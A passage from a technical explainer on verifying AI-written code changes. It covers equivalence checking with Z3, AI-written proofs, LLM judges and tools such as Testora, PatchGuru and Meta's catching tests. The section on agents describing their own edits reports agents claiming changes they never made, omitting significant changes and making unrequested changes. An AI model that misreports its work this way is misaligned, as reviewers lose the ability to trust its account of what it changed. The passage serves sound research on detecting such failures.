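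Finally, a tool can't report effects it doesn't record. DIFUZZI compares return values and printed output, but not files or data that the rest of the program shares. If an agent's version of `price` returned the right amounts but also saved each customer's purchases to a file, DIFUZZI would find no difference. Behaviour checks can also miss slowdowns. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 774 refactorings passed every behaviour check, but 208 of them ran more slowly than the code they replaced. A rewritten image parser took about thirty times as long to produce the same results.

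## Checking semantic equivalence

Running two versions of a program on many inputs leaves some doubt about the inputs nobody tried. Semantic-equivalence checking aims to remove that doubt with an argument that covers every input in a stated set X. Let obs(f, x) be everything that somebody chooses to observe when program f runs on input x. The old and new versions are *semantically equivalent* if

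obs(old, x) = obs(new, x) for every x in X.

Fuzzing approximates this by trying a sample of X.

### Choosing the inputs and observations

The answer depends on both choices. If X contains only customers who aren't members, the agent's version of `price` is equivalent to the old one. Adding members to X makes them differ, because a member who spends exactly 100 pays more. Similarly, the mutant that used `> 99` was equivalent only while totals were whole numbers.

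Suppose an edit makes `price` take a second longer, write every total to a log, or give a clearer error message when a total is text. If the shop compares only prices and error types, the edited version still counts as equivalent. But the slower checkout might lose customers, the log might break a privacy rule, and another program might search for the old error message.

Comparing return values can also miss a change in what callers can do with them. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou et al., 2026) describes a Java edit to a method that returns a list of words. Both versions return the same words, but the old list was an independent copy and the new one is a fixed-size view of the program's internal data, so a caller who tries to add a word now gets an error.

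In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) define equivalence for Java refactorings by what code outside the program can observe. They compare return values, printed output, errors and visible changes of state, using only the public methods that both versions share. Under this definition, a programmer can reorganise private code freely.

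Exact equality is sometimes too strict. Adding decimal numbers in a different order can change the last digit through rounding, which wouldn't matter to many callers. In such cases, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, suggest replacing equality with a looser relation, such as a limit on the relative error. They warn that if the relation is too loose, an edit could drop behaviour that callers need and still pass the check.

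### Why no procedure works for every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. It follows that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs either. Let `q` be any program that takes no input, prints nothing and raises no errors, and compare these two versions:

```python
def old():
    return 0

def new():
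    q()
    return 0
```

The two programs are equivalent exactly when `q` halts. A tool that always decided equivalence correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This result rules out only a tool that handles every program and always gives a correct answer. Real tools accept fewer kinds of program, limit how long the programs run, or sometimes return "unknown". `price` is an easy case because it has no loops and uses only simple arithmetic.

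### Asking a solver about `price`

Z3 is a *solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The code below uses it to search for a total and a membership status for which the two versions give different results. In this code, Z3's `/` rounds whole-number division down, as `//` does in Python.

```python
from z3 import *

t, m = Int("t"), Bool("m")
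old = If(And(m, t >= 100), t - t / 10, t)
new = If(And(m, t > 100), t - t / 10, t)
solve(t >= 0, old != new)
```

Z3 returns `t = 100, m = True`. The versions can differ only if one gives the discount and the other doesn't, which requires a member whose total is at least 100 but not more than 100.

If `new` uses `t > 99` instead, Z3 reports that there is no solution. This proves equivalence for every whole-number total from 0 upwards, whereas running both versions on every total up to 10,000 covers only those totals. Changing `Int` to `Real` extends the search to fractions, so Z3 can then find a difference at a total such as 99.5.

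The proof about the formulas applies to the program only if the formulas describe the program correctly. Python's integers, like Z3's, have no maximum. In a language whose integers wrap around after reaching a maximum, the formulas would have to include that behaviour.

### Loops, data structures and libraries

*Symbolic execution* builds such formulas automatically. It runs the program with symbols in place of actual values and splits the run in two at each decision. The old version of `price` has three paths: the customer isn't a member, the member spends less than 100, or the member spends at least 100. The tool records the condition and result for each path, then uses a solver to check each pair of old and new paths for an input that follows both but gives different results. Only one of the nine pairs here has such an input.

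Loops make this much harder. If a program checks each item in a basket with one `if`, a basket of 20 items allows over a million paths. *Bounded checking* limits the number of paths by following each loop for only a fixed number of rounds. With a limit of 14, it would miss a mistake that appears only when a basket has 15 items.

Godlin and Strichman's *regression verification* uses the similarity between two versions of a program. It pairs each old function with its new counterpart and treats a loop as a function that calls itself. It then assumes that paired calls inside the functions return the same result when they receive the same arguments, and checks whether the rest of the code is equivalent. This is a form of induction, so it can cover any number of loop iterations or recursive calls.

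*Translation validation* checks each translated program against its original, instead of proving in advance that the translator always works. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed it for compilers in 1998. It also suits AI translators, because nobody knows how to prove that a language model always translates correctly.

| Method | What a successful check establishes | Common obstacles |
|---|---|---|
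| Symbolic execution | No difference on the paths explored, or on any input if it explored them all | The number of paths grows too fast |
| Bounded checking | No difference in runs that stay within the bound | Mistakes that need longer runs |
| Regression verification | The same results whenever both versions finish | A new algorithm whose loops don't match the old ones |
| Translation validation | Equivalence for one translated program, within the limits of the method used | The original and translation represent data differently |

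Any of these methods can fail when the two programs store the same data differently. A C program may store a list as a plain block of memory, while its Rust translation stores the length and other details alongside it. The tool has to treat both as the same list, even after the programs change it. It also needs a description of what each called library function does, and if that description is wrong, the tool can "prove" something false about the real program.

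These methods work best on restricted programs. The Linux kernel runs small extensions, called eBPF programs, for tasks such as filtering network traffic, and it accepts only those it can show will finish. In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate 115 of them from C to Rust. Their tool executed both versions symbolically and used Z3 to check whether the return values, stored data or output events could differ. It proved 109 of the translations equivalent and three partly equivalent. The remaining three were too complex for the tool to finish checking.

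The proofs leave out runs in which the C program breaks certain safety rules, because a good Rust translation should behave differently there. The project also found nine bugs in the original programs. One was in Katran, which Meta uses to spread network traffic across servers. Someone had typed `=` instead of `==`, so the code overwrote a value instead of comparing it.

### Proofs written by AI

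A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Writing such proofs used to take experts a long time, but AI agents can now write many of them. The agent doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the proof assistant rejects invalid proofs.

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) tested this approach on 519 C programs that GPT-6 Sol had translated into Rust. The programs averaged 13 lines, the longest had 154, and most were algorithms that work on numbers, arrays or text. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote proofs for the proof assistant Rocq that the Rust program can do only what the C program could do. This one-way relation, called *refinement*, is useful because C leaves the result of some operations undefined, and in those cases the Rust version may do anything.

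| Result | Translations |
|---|---|
| Proved correct for all valid inputs, however long the program runs | 486 |
| Real difference found | 3 |
| False alarm | 23 |
| No result, because the program used unsupported features | 7 |

One of the real differences appears only when a text is more than four billion characters long. The C program stores the length in a variable too small to hold it, so it treats a text of 2³² + 3 characters as having three, copies three characters and continues. The Rust program tries to process the whole text and crashes. Random testing would be very unlikely to find this difference. The other two appear only when the computer runs out of memory, and Kim and colleagues note that some people would accept those translations as correct.

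The tool raised the false alarms because it compares compiled code. For example, C doesn't define what happens when a program adds 1 to the largest number it can store, but the compiled program still produces a specific result, which the tool compared with the Rust version's. Even so, the older methods did much worse on the same translations. VERT, which combines random testing with bounded checking, validated 158, reported a difference in 132 and gave no result for 229. The new tool proved 120 of those 132 translations correct, and Kim and colleagues found that VERT's reports on those 120 were all false alarms. More than half came from invalid inputs, such as a length that didn't match the array.

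A proof or counterexample took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Larger programs take much longer. For the largest that Kim and colleagues tried, an image-compression library with 312 lines of C, the agent needed 12.6 hours for the proof about reading images and 7 hours for the one about writing them. The tool covers only a few file operations, and people had to specify the valid inputs for each of the 519 smaller programs.

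Ye and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write faster versions of 189 short functions and to prove that each new version always returned the same result as the original on valid inputs. They used Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The model succeeded for 156 of the functions. One of these finds the longest increasing sequence within a list. The model's version used a table of partial answers instead of a search that could double in size with every extra item, and it ran over 4,000 times as fast.

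The agent also wrote 92 proved rewrites of functions in 17 larger applications. It chose which functions to rewrite and avoided those that read files or used the network, so this number isn't a success rate. The applications were AI translations into Lean from languages such as C and Go. The proofs show that each faster function is equivalent to the one in the Lean translation, but only testing supports the translation's equivalence to the original program. Across the 40 applications that Ye and colleagues translated, the Lean versions passed 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed.

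Most companies' code isn't written in Lean, and much of it depends on databases and other outside services. These results show that AI can prove equivalence for many small, self-contained functions, but they don't show that it can do so for a typical edit to a large Python or Java application.

A failed proof is also hard to interpret. The new code may be wrong, or the agent may not have found the right argument. Proofs can also stop working after a harmless edit, because they often refer to details of how the code is written. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) found this when testing Lean proofs on short functions, although changing a single name repaired many of the broken proofs.

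Proving a translator correct once removes the need to prove each translation separately. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a language model wrote about 6,000 lines of Rocq with human guidance. The main theorem is that one stage of a compiler preserves the behaviour of every program that finishes. A one-time proof works for a fixed set of translation rules, but not for an agent that may rewrite code in any way.

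A reviewer still has to check what an agent has proved. A proof that the two versions of `price` agree for totals above 100 would be valid, but it wouldn't cover a total of exactly 100. In both AI-proof projects, the statement to be proved was fixed, so the agent couldn't replace it with an easier one.

### Asking a language model whether behaviour changed

A language model can also read two versions and judge whether they behave the same. This is quick and works on code that no proof tool supports, but the model can miss a real difference or report one that doesn't exist.

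In a May 2026 study, Gheyi and colleagues gave models 226 faulty Java refactorings from bug reports about popular programming tools. In 185 cases the new code didn't compile. The other 41 changed the program's behaviour, so they are more relevant to silent changes. In one, the original code read the first item of a list only if a condition was true. The refactored code read it before checking the condition, so it crashed when the list was empty.

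For a behaviour change, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model also wrote a test that passed on one version and failed on the other. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B each got 38 of the 41 right on their first run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 40. The programs had at most 28 lines, though, and some of the bug reports had been public since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. GPT-5.4 got only 24 of the 41 right when the researchers turned off the randomness in its answers.

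Because all 226 refactorings were faulty, these scores don't measure false alarms. In a separate test on 50 correct refactorings, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged two and GPT-OSS-20B seven. Refactorings in larger projects were harder to judge. GPT-5.4 received only the changed lines of 44 refactorings in real projects, and it answered "unknown" for 18, usually because the answer depended on code it hadn't received.

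*Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Gheyi and colleagues, August 2026) reports less favourable results. The study used 217 edits that the refactoring tool Rope made to a language-processing library. An experienced Python developer judged that 64 of them changed behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, using the most common answer from three runs, flagged 91% of those 64 edits (its *recall*), but only 67% of all the edits it flagged were among the 64 (its *precision*).

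GPT-5.2 found all 64 but flagged 197 of the 217 edits, including 133 that the developer considered harmless. Much of the disagreement arose because the developer judged only what the changed lines showed, while GPT-5.2 also accounted for how other code might use the program. For example, one edit moved part of a method into a new method. GPT-5.2 flagged it because a subclass (a customised version of the class) could replace the new method and change the result. Oliveira and colleagues call this reasoning technically sound, but the edit contained no sign of such a subclass.

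Not all 133 should therefore be treated as plain errors, but a reviewer would still struggle to use a judge that flags 91% of edits. Telling the model exactly which callers and effects matter might help, although the developer and the models all received the same written criteria.

### Testing the judgement with generated code

SemaDiff, which Ayub and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a language model to write code and tests instead of asking for its opinion. To get tests that run on both versions even when a refactoring has renamed methods, it works in four steps:

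1. It finds the code that the edit changed and any unchanged code that calls it.
2. A model writes an extra class that reaches the changed code through public methods available in both versions.
3. The model writes tests for the extra class and the unchanged callers, aiming for cases where the edit might matter.
4. SemaDiff runs the same tests on both versions and reports a change if any result differs.

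In one edit, a developer renamed a private method from `defensiveCopy` to `clone`. The extra class called a public method that used the private one, so the same test worked before and after the renaming. Tests of the extra classes exposed about 98% of the changes that SemaDiff found, while tests of the projects' own calling code exposed only about 15%.

Ayub and colleagues tested SemaDiff on 183 edits from seven Java projects. Each edit included some refactoring, and the researchers judged by hand that 95 also changed behaviour. They compared SemaDiff, which used GPT-5, with three language models that only read the edits.

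| Method | Correct overall | Alarms that were right | Changes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemaDiff | 76% | 100% | 59% |
| Models that read the edits | 78–86% | 81–84% | 77–92% |

SemaDiff raised no false alarms, but it found only 53 of the 95 changes. The 59% figure excludes edits on which it failed to run. When it reported that an edit preserved behaviour, it was right only about 69% of the time. Reading the edits gave more correct answers overall, so running code isn't better in every respect.

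SemaDiff's advantage is that each alarm comes with a test anyone can rerun. A reviewer could first ask a model to read the edit, then look for a test that confirms any change in behavior the model suspects. If no test confirms it, the edit may still change behavior. A confirmed difference could still be intended, and the researchers counted any added functionality as a change, including making a private method public.

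### When equivalence is the right goal

Equivalence checking suits refactoring, optimisation and ports to another language, because these tasks are meant to preserve the program's behaviour. The old version, including its bugs, can therefore serve as the oracle. An optimisation also needs a speed measurement, since a proof of equal results doesn't show that the new version is faster.

A feature edit is supposed to change behaviour, so the two versions shouldn't be equivalent on every input. Equivalence can still cover the inputs that the feature shouldn't affect:

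obs(old, x) = obs(new, x) for every x in X that the request doesn't cover.

Take the earlier request for 20% off members' totals of 500 or more, where the agent also changed `>=` to `>` at 100. Using `old`, `t` and `m` from the earlier code, the reviewer can exclude the requested change from the search:

```python
requested = And(m, t >= 500)
new = If(requested, t - t / 5,
         If(And(m, t > 100), t - t / 10, t))
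solve(t >= 0, Not(requested), old != new)
```

Z3 again returns `t = 100, m = True`. The thousands of intended price changes don't appear. Correcting the comparison would let Z3 prove that the edit affects nobody else. Ye and colleagues describe a similar restriction for optimised code that only has to be correct on certain inputs.

This check can't reveal an omission, such as a forgotten 20% discount. Someone also has to define the affected inputs correctly. If the reviewer excluded all members who spend at least 100, Z3 would find no difference and the mistake would go unnoticed.

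Some features change the result for every input, which leaves no unaffected inputs to compare. For example, the shop may want `price` to return a currency code along with the amount. The reviewer can instead compare only part of each result, ignoring the currency code and requiring every amount to stay the same.

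## Telling intended changes from unintended ones

To exclude the requested discount from Z3's search, the reviewer had to know exactly which customers the request covered. A tool that only compares two versions lacks this information, so it reports requested and unrequested differences without distinguishing them. The same one-character edit to `price` can be right or wrong depending on what the shop asked for.

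| Request | Agent's edit | Inputs on which the versions differ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the function | `>= 100` becomes `> 100` | 1 | Wrong |
| Start the discount above 100 | `>= 100` becomes `> 100` | 1 | Right |
| Raise the threshold to 200 | The threshold stays at 100 | 0 | Wrong, because 100 prices should have changed |
| Raise the threshold to 200 | `>= 100` becomes `> 100` | 1 | Wrong, because 99 more prices should have changed |

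Comparing the versions can't reveal an omission like the unchanged threshold, but the half-finished edit in the last row could mislead a reviewer even more. The only difference the comparison finds is that a member who spends 100 now pays full price, as the shop wanted. A reviewer who approves this change may assume the agent finished the job, even though members who spend 101 to 199 still get the discount.

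Finding an omitted change requires a statement of what should have changed. If the threshold should be 200, the test `price(150, True) == 150` is one such statement. It fails on both versions because both return 135.

| Old version | New version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes | Test fails | The edit changed established behaviour, perhaps on purpose |
| Test fails | Test passes | The edit added the behaviour that the test checks |
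| Test fails | Test fails | The edit left the behaviour out, or the test is wrong |

Tools often discard tests that fail on both versions, since a broken test would also fail on both. This makes sense when looking for regressions, but it also discards evidence of omissions.

### Reading the intention from a pull request

Whoever submits a pull request usually describes it in a title, a summary and commit messages. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, used this text as an oracle. Pradel's tool, Testora, works in three steps:

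1. A language model reads the edit and its description and writes up to 40 tests, half for ordinary use and half for unusual cases.
2. Testora runs each test on both versions. It drops tests that raise an error on both, and differences that disappear when it runs the test again.
3. For each remaining difference, the model answers five questions. Is the difference more than a change of wording or format? Could randomness explain it? Does the test use only public functions? Are its inputs valid? Does the new output match the developer's intention?

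Testora reports a change only if all five answers indicate that it is real and unintended. In one pull request to SciPy, a scientific library for Python, the developer wanted a function that estimates entropy to support more kinds of array. For the same list of numbers, the function returned 2.3588 before the edit and 2.5285 after it. Nothing in the description suggested that results should change, so Testora reported the difference. In another SciPy pull request, the last digits of a result changed, but the developer had promised better precision, so Testora did not report it.

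Pradel ran Testora on hundreds of pull requests to four Python projects and found 19 regressions that developers had merged without noticing. Later fixes had already removed six of them. Pradel reported the other 13, and developers confirmed ten and fixed eight of those. Testora also found 11 edits that had accidentally fixed a bug. Maintainers may want to know about these too, for example to mention them in release notes.

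The judging step made many mistakes. Pradel labelled 164 behavioural differences by hand, 25 of them unintended. The classifier caught about 15 of the unintended ones (60%) and raised about 11 false alarms, so 58% of its alarms were right. A simpler version that checked only whether the change was intended caught 91%, but three-quarters of its alarms were false. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is now old, so a current model might well do better. Testora also missed any unintended change that its tests never triggered, and the 60% doesn't count those.

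Hu and colleagues took the 70 pull requests in which only their tool, DiffTestGen, had found a difference and passed up to five tests from each to Testora's classifier. The classifier flagged seven of the pull requests. The researchers checked these by hand and found that five were real regressions and two were false alarms. Developers had already fixed two of the five regressions.

Five out of seven is encouraging, but nobody checked the 63 pull requests that the classifier let through. If it again caught 60% of the regressions, those 63 would contain about three more. Limiting the sample to five tests could also hide a harmful difference in a pull request with many intended ones, because all five tests may show only intended differences.

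### Writing down what should change

Testora has nothing to judge when the two versions agree, so it can't detect an edit that does too little. Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, address this by having a language model turn the description into checks before comparing anything. The model sorts the expected behaviour into what should stay the same, what should change and what is new. For the request to raise the threshold to 200, the checks could look like this:

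```python
for t in [0, 50, 99, 200, 300]:        # should stay the same
    assert new(t, True) == old(t, True)
for t in [100, 150, 199]:              # should change
    assert new(t, True) == t
```

If the agent leaves the threshold at 100, the check for a total of 100 fails. If the agent only changes `>=` to `>`, that check passes but the check for 150 fails.

PatchGuru found a similar mistake in marshmallow, a data-validation library. A developer had changed its URL validator to accept file URLs without a host name, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`. PatchGuru first wrote a check for lowercase URLs, which passed. It then extended the check to URLs starting with `FILE://`, and the new version rejected one. The old version had rejected it too, so comparing the two versions on that URL would have shown no difference.

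Le-Cong and colleagues tested PatchGuru on 400 recent pull requests. It raised 39 warnings, of which 24 (62%) were correct, including seven where the error was in the documentation rather than the code. On the same pull requests, Testora found seven of the 24 problems, and only 32% of its warnings were correct. PatchGuru's checks also caught 70% of a set of planted faults, compared with 58% for the projects' own tests, and the two together caught 81%.

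PatchGuru handles only edits to a single function, which excludes many of the edits agents make. It also assumes that the old version was correct wherever the request doesn't apply. The checks depend on how well the model reads the text, so in a second round of review a model tries to separate real bugs from badly written checks.

ORION, a newer tool, handles edits to several functions. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an edit to yt-dlp, a video downloader. A developer wanted the program to skip broken Vimeo videos embedded in Patreon posts. The new code checked each video's address first, but passed it in a form the checking function couldn't read, so every working video looked broken. Tests of the stated goal would use broken videos, so they would pass. ORION had also recorded the requirement that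 working videos download as before, and the test for that failed.

On a benchmark of 77 pull requests that caused regressions and 77 that didn't, ORION reached an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for Testora using the same model. F1 combines the share of regressions found with the share of alarms that are right, and its maximum is 1. Both scores are below the 0.67 that a tool would get by flagging every pull request in the benchmark. A trial on 1,459 recently merged pull requests gives better evidence that ORION's reports are worth reading. It led to nine reproducible bug reports, and maintainers confirmed eight. The number of bugs ORION missed in those pull requests is unknown.

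### Catching tests at Meta

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest industrial trial of these ideas, described in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*. They generate tests when an engineer submits an edit, in the hope that some will pass on the old version and fail on the new one. They call such a test a *weak catch*, and a *strong catch* if the failure reveals a real bug rather than an intended change or a mistake in the test.

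One of their two methods treats the edit as a mutant of the old version. A language model writes tests to kill it, on the assumption that the edit is faulty. This is a direct way to look for differences, but the model does not try to work out which ones the engineer wanted.

The other method tries to infer the intention, and it works like this:

1. A language model reads the code, title and summary of the edit and describes what the engineer was trying to do.
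2. It lists ways in which an attempt to do that could go wrong.
3. For each risk, it plants the corresponding mistake in a copy of the old version.
4. It writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant.
5. The system runs the test on the engineer's actual edit. A failure there is a weak catch.

Suppose the shop asks for 20% off members' totals of 500 or more. The model might list "the existing discount at 100 could change" as a risk and make a mutant with `total > 100`. The test `price(100, True) == 90` kills that mutant, and it also fails on the agent's edit. If the coupling effect holds, a test written for one mistake will often catch similar ones, so the agent's mistake doesn't have to match the mutant exactly.

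Becker and colleagues compared the two methods against test generators that were not given the edit. TestGen-LLM writes tests for the old version, and ACH, described earlier, writes tests that kill mutants of that version.

| Method | Tests generated | Tests that were weak catches | Edits with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM | 4,499 | 2.0% | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| ACH | 754 | 0.8% | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
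| Edit treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| Intention and risks inferred | 811 | 6.4% | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

Showing the model the edit made little difference by itself (4.0%, against 3.6% for TestGen-LLM). Having it also consider what could go wrong roughly doubled the rate, with about half as many tests per edit. The percentages cover only edits for which a method produced a test, and they include weak catches, so they don't show which method finds more bugs.

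### Filtering out false alarms

Most weak catches are false alarms, and Meta uses two kinds of filter to remove them. The rule-based filter checks the edit, the test and the record of the run for known patterns. A failure is probably a false alarm if the test server was down, if the test replaced part of the program with a faulty stand-in, or if the test required items to appear in a particular order. Other patterns suggest an unintended change, such as a list that is suddenly empty although the edit didn't touch it, or any change in behaviour when the engineer was only refactoring.

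The other filter asks language models whether the failure looks unexpected, given the edit and its inferred intention. Llama 3.3 70B answers yes or no, and the system converts the answer into a score using the probability the model assigned to it. Several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, also rate the likelihood of a bug as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median.

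Discarding the weak catches with the lowest model scores cut human review by about 70%. Becker and colleagues also report that the models were right more than 98% of the time when they labeled a catch a false alarm. They caution readers not to make much of this figure, because nearly all the weak catches were false alarms and a filter that rejected every one would also have scored very high. They believe the filter discarded no real bugs, but they don't report a count that would prove it.

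Some evidence suggests that the filters respond to real problems. They tended to rate weak catches as more suspicious for edits that Meta's engineers had rejected or abandoned than for accepted edits. This pattern was fairly clear for the method that treats the edit as a mutant, but for the method that infers the intention, only one of six comparisons was statistically significant. Engineers also abandon edits for reasons unrelated to bugs. The rules and the two model scores agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict, so they may detect different things, or some of them may be mostly noise.

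### Asking whether a change is expected

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the researchers picked promising weak catches and contacted 41 engineers about them. Eight of the catches were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Of the other four, two led engineers to add protective code, and in two cases engineers dropped the edit.

The messages described the change in behaviour, as in "This expression used to be true and is now false. Is that expected?", and didn't include a test to debug. An engineer who has just written the edit can often answer in seconds, and dismissing a false alarm never took more than a few minutes. A failing test takes longer, because the engineer has to work out what it does and whether the test or the program is at fault. With these messages, they need to do that only if the change surprises them.

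A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a share *p* of the questions reveals a real bug and dismissing a false alarm takes *c* minutes, the time lost to false alarms for each bug found is

*c* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The 41 questions turned up 8 bugs and 33 false alarms, or about four false alarms per bug. At three minutes per false alarm, engineers lose about 12 minutes for each bug found. If they had to study a test for half an hour each time, they would lose about two hours. A less accurate tool can therefore be worth using if engineers can answer its questions quickly.

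Becker and colleagues point out that an engineer can easily judge a value that flips from true to false, but can take far longer to judge a change that reorders some items in a large data structure. Their rules therefore favour catches that an engineer could dismiss quickly. This saves time, but it may favour simple bugs over complicated ones.

The results come with several other limits:

- Meta ran the system only on edits that a separate model had flagged as high-risk. This probably helps explain why half of the bugs were serious, and ordinary edits might yield fewer.
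- The numbers are small. With 8 successes in 41 attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%.
- People chose which catches to ask about, so the rate doesn't apply to weak catches in general.
- The study doesn't measure how many bugs in the edits went undetected.
- An engineer who wrongly answers "yes, that's expected" turns a real bug into a false alarm.

The system also can't detect omissions, because a weak catch has to pass on the old version. If the shop wanted the threshold raised to 200 and the agent forgot, a test of the new threshold would fail on the old version, so the system would never use it.

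Meta recommends catching tests for code written by agents, since engineers don't have to review or maintain the tests. But the questions were easy to answer partly because they went to the person who had written the edit. When an agent writes the edit, the questions have to go to whoever requested the work. The shop's owner can easily say whether a member who spends 100 should pay 90 or 100, but probably can't say whether an internal setting should have changed from true to false. A tool would first have to trace the setting to something a customer would notice.

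### Tests that record the change

Haratian and colleagues built ADAPT, an agent whose tests fail on the old version and pass on the new one, the reverse of catching tests. They can show a reviewer what an edit does and detect later edits that break a requested change.

ADAPT's tests seem to check behaviour that matters to the change. Four people rated 70 of those written with GPT-5 mini on this, and the average score was 4.5 out of 5. In 64% of cases, the raters thought ADAPT's test covered something the developer's test didn't. In 78% of cases, they thought the developer's test covered something ADAPT's didn't, so ADAPT's tests are better as an addition to developers' tests than as a replacement.

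ADAPT doesn't use the bug report, so it has to treat the edited program as correct. This assumption worked in the experiment because every edit was a developer's accepted fix, so the code mostly did what people wanted. Haratian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows whether a test is sensitive to the change, not whether the change is correct.

A test that a language model writes for a faulty code change may pass only if the fault is present. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. They gave a language model the old code and the faulty new code and had it write a test for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4–4.8% exposed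 it. Most of the others gave no useful signal.

Because of the Regression Only Trap, most test generators would also have discarded the tests that exposed a fault. After several later commits, 83–91% of the harmful tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Anyone who repaired the fault would have seen a failing test and might have concluded that the repair was wrong. Someone who knows what change was requested should therefore confirm the expected value before a test like `price(100, True) == 100` is added to the suite.

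### When the agent describes its own edit

Testora, PatchGuru, ORION and Meta's system all rely on text that somebody wrote about the edit. With AI-written code, that is often the agent itself. Suppose the shop asked only for a tidier function, and the agent changed `>=` to `>`. A tool that trusts the agent's description could reach any of these conclusions:

| Agent's description | Likely judgement of the change from 90 to 100 |
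|---|---|
| "Tidied `price`. No change in behaviour." | Unintended, so the tool raises an alarm |
| "Tidied `price` and its discount rule." | Unclear |
| "The discount now applies above 100." | Intended, so the tool stays silent |

The tool works best in the top row, where the agent changes something and doesn't mention it. In the bottom row, the agent describes the change honestly, but the shop didn't ask for it. This can easily happen when an agent misunderstands a request, because its code and description will share the misunderstanding.

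The code can cause a similar problem. Testora's classifier receives the edit as well as the description, and Meta's system infers the developer's intention partly from the code. A model given `total > 100` may infer that the developer wanted the discount to start above 100, and then judge the edit by that inference.

Agents' descriptions are also sometimes wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. They also classified 432 partly or badly mismatched cases by hand. The agent claimed a change it hadn't made in 45.4% of these and left out significant changes in another 22.0%. Such omissions were the most common problem in refactoring.

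A tool that writes checks from the description can catch a false claim more easily than a missing one. If the agent claims to have raised the threshold to 200 but hasn't, the check for a total of 150 will fail. Testora, by contrast, would find no difference in behavior to compare with the claim.

The 1.7% figure is weak evidence of how often agents leave small behaviour changes out of their descriptions. The automatic score behind it compared the length of the description with the size of the edit, and checked whether the types of file and task matched. The `price` edit, described as a tidy-up, would probably pass. Even by its own standard, the score found only 55% of the badly mismatched pull requests in a hand-labelled sample.

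*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) measured how closely pull request descriptions resembled their commit messages. Agents' pull requests scored 0.86 and people's scored 0.88. But when an agent writes both texts, they can match closely and still leave out the same change, including an unintended one. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents made unintended changes inside functions in up to 59% of cases on coding tasks, depending on the setup, but rarely altered the functions' public interfaces.

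The original request is a safer source, because somebody wrote it before the agent made any choices. PatchGuru already reads linked bug reports as well as the description, and in the marshmallow example only the bug report specified which addresses the program should accept. Requests are often incomplete, though. Wang, Pradel and Liu could not judge most of the differing patches they examined because the issue texts were incomplete.

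The person making the request can fill some of these gaps in advance by stating the expected difference, such as "members who spend 100 to 199 will pay full price, and nobody else's price will change". A tool can then check totals from 100 to 199 for missing changes and all other totals for unwanted ones, without using the agent's description.

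## Cost and coverage compared

A person can state in a minute or two what an edit should change. Checking the edit against that statement takes machine time, often a language model, and a person to look at any odd results. The four techniques need these in different proportions and give different kinds of assurance.

| | Mutation testing | Property-based testing | Differential execution | Semantic-equivalence checking |
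|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Tests that pass | A rule and an input generator | Two versions that run, and inputs | Two versions, and an exact statement of inputs and observations |
| Can reveal | Behaviour that the tests don't check | Broken rules, including some omissions | Changes on the inputs tried | Changes on any input in the stated set |
| Can't reveal | Whether the edit is right | Faults that no rule covers | Omissions, or whether anyone wanted a change | Omissions, or effects outside the stated observations |
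| A clean result means | The tests catch the planted faults | No input tried broke the rule | The versions agreed on every input tried | The versions agree on the whole set |
| Main cost | Mutants × test time | Finding good rules | Building and running both versions, then judging differences | Describing the code to a solver, or writing a proof |

Any of the four would take seconds on `price`. Running time and setup effort start to matter when the tests take minutes or the code needs a database to run.

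### Mutants times test time

The machine time for mutation testing is easy to estimate:

machine time = number of mutants × time to run the tests once.

Suppose a repository's tests take two minutes to run. Mutating the whole repository might produce 20,000 mutants, and testing them all would take 40,000 minutes, or about 667 machine-hours. Mutating only the lines that an edit changed might produce 50 mutants, which would take 100 minutes to test. Using many machines at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine time.

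Engineers have several other ways to save time:

- Run only the tests that reach the mutated line, which a coverage report can identify. If those tests take 12 seconds instead of two minutes, the 50 mutants need 10 minutes.
- Stop at the first failing test, since one is enough to kill a mutant. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, report that Google's tests killed 87.5% of mutants. If the first failure came halfway through the run on average, stopping there would save about 44% of the time.
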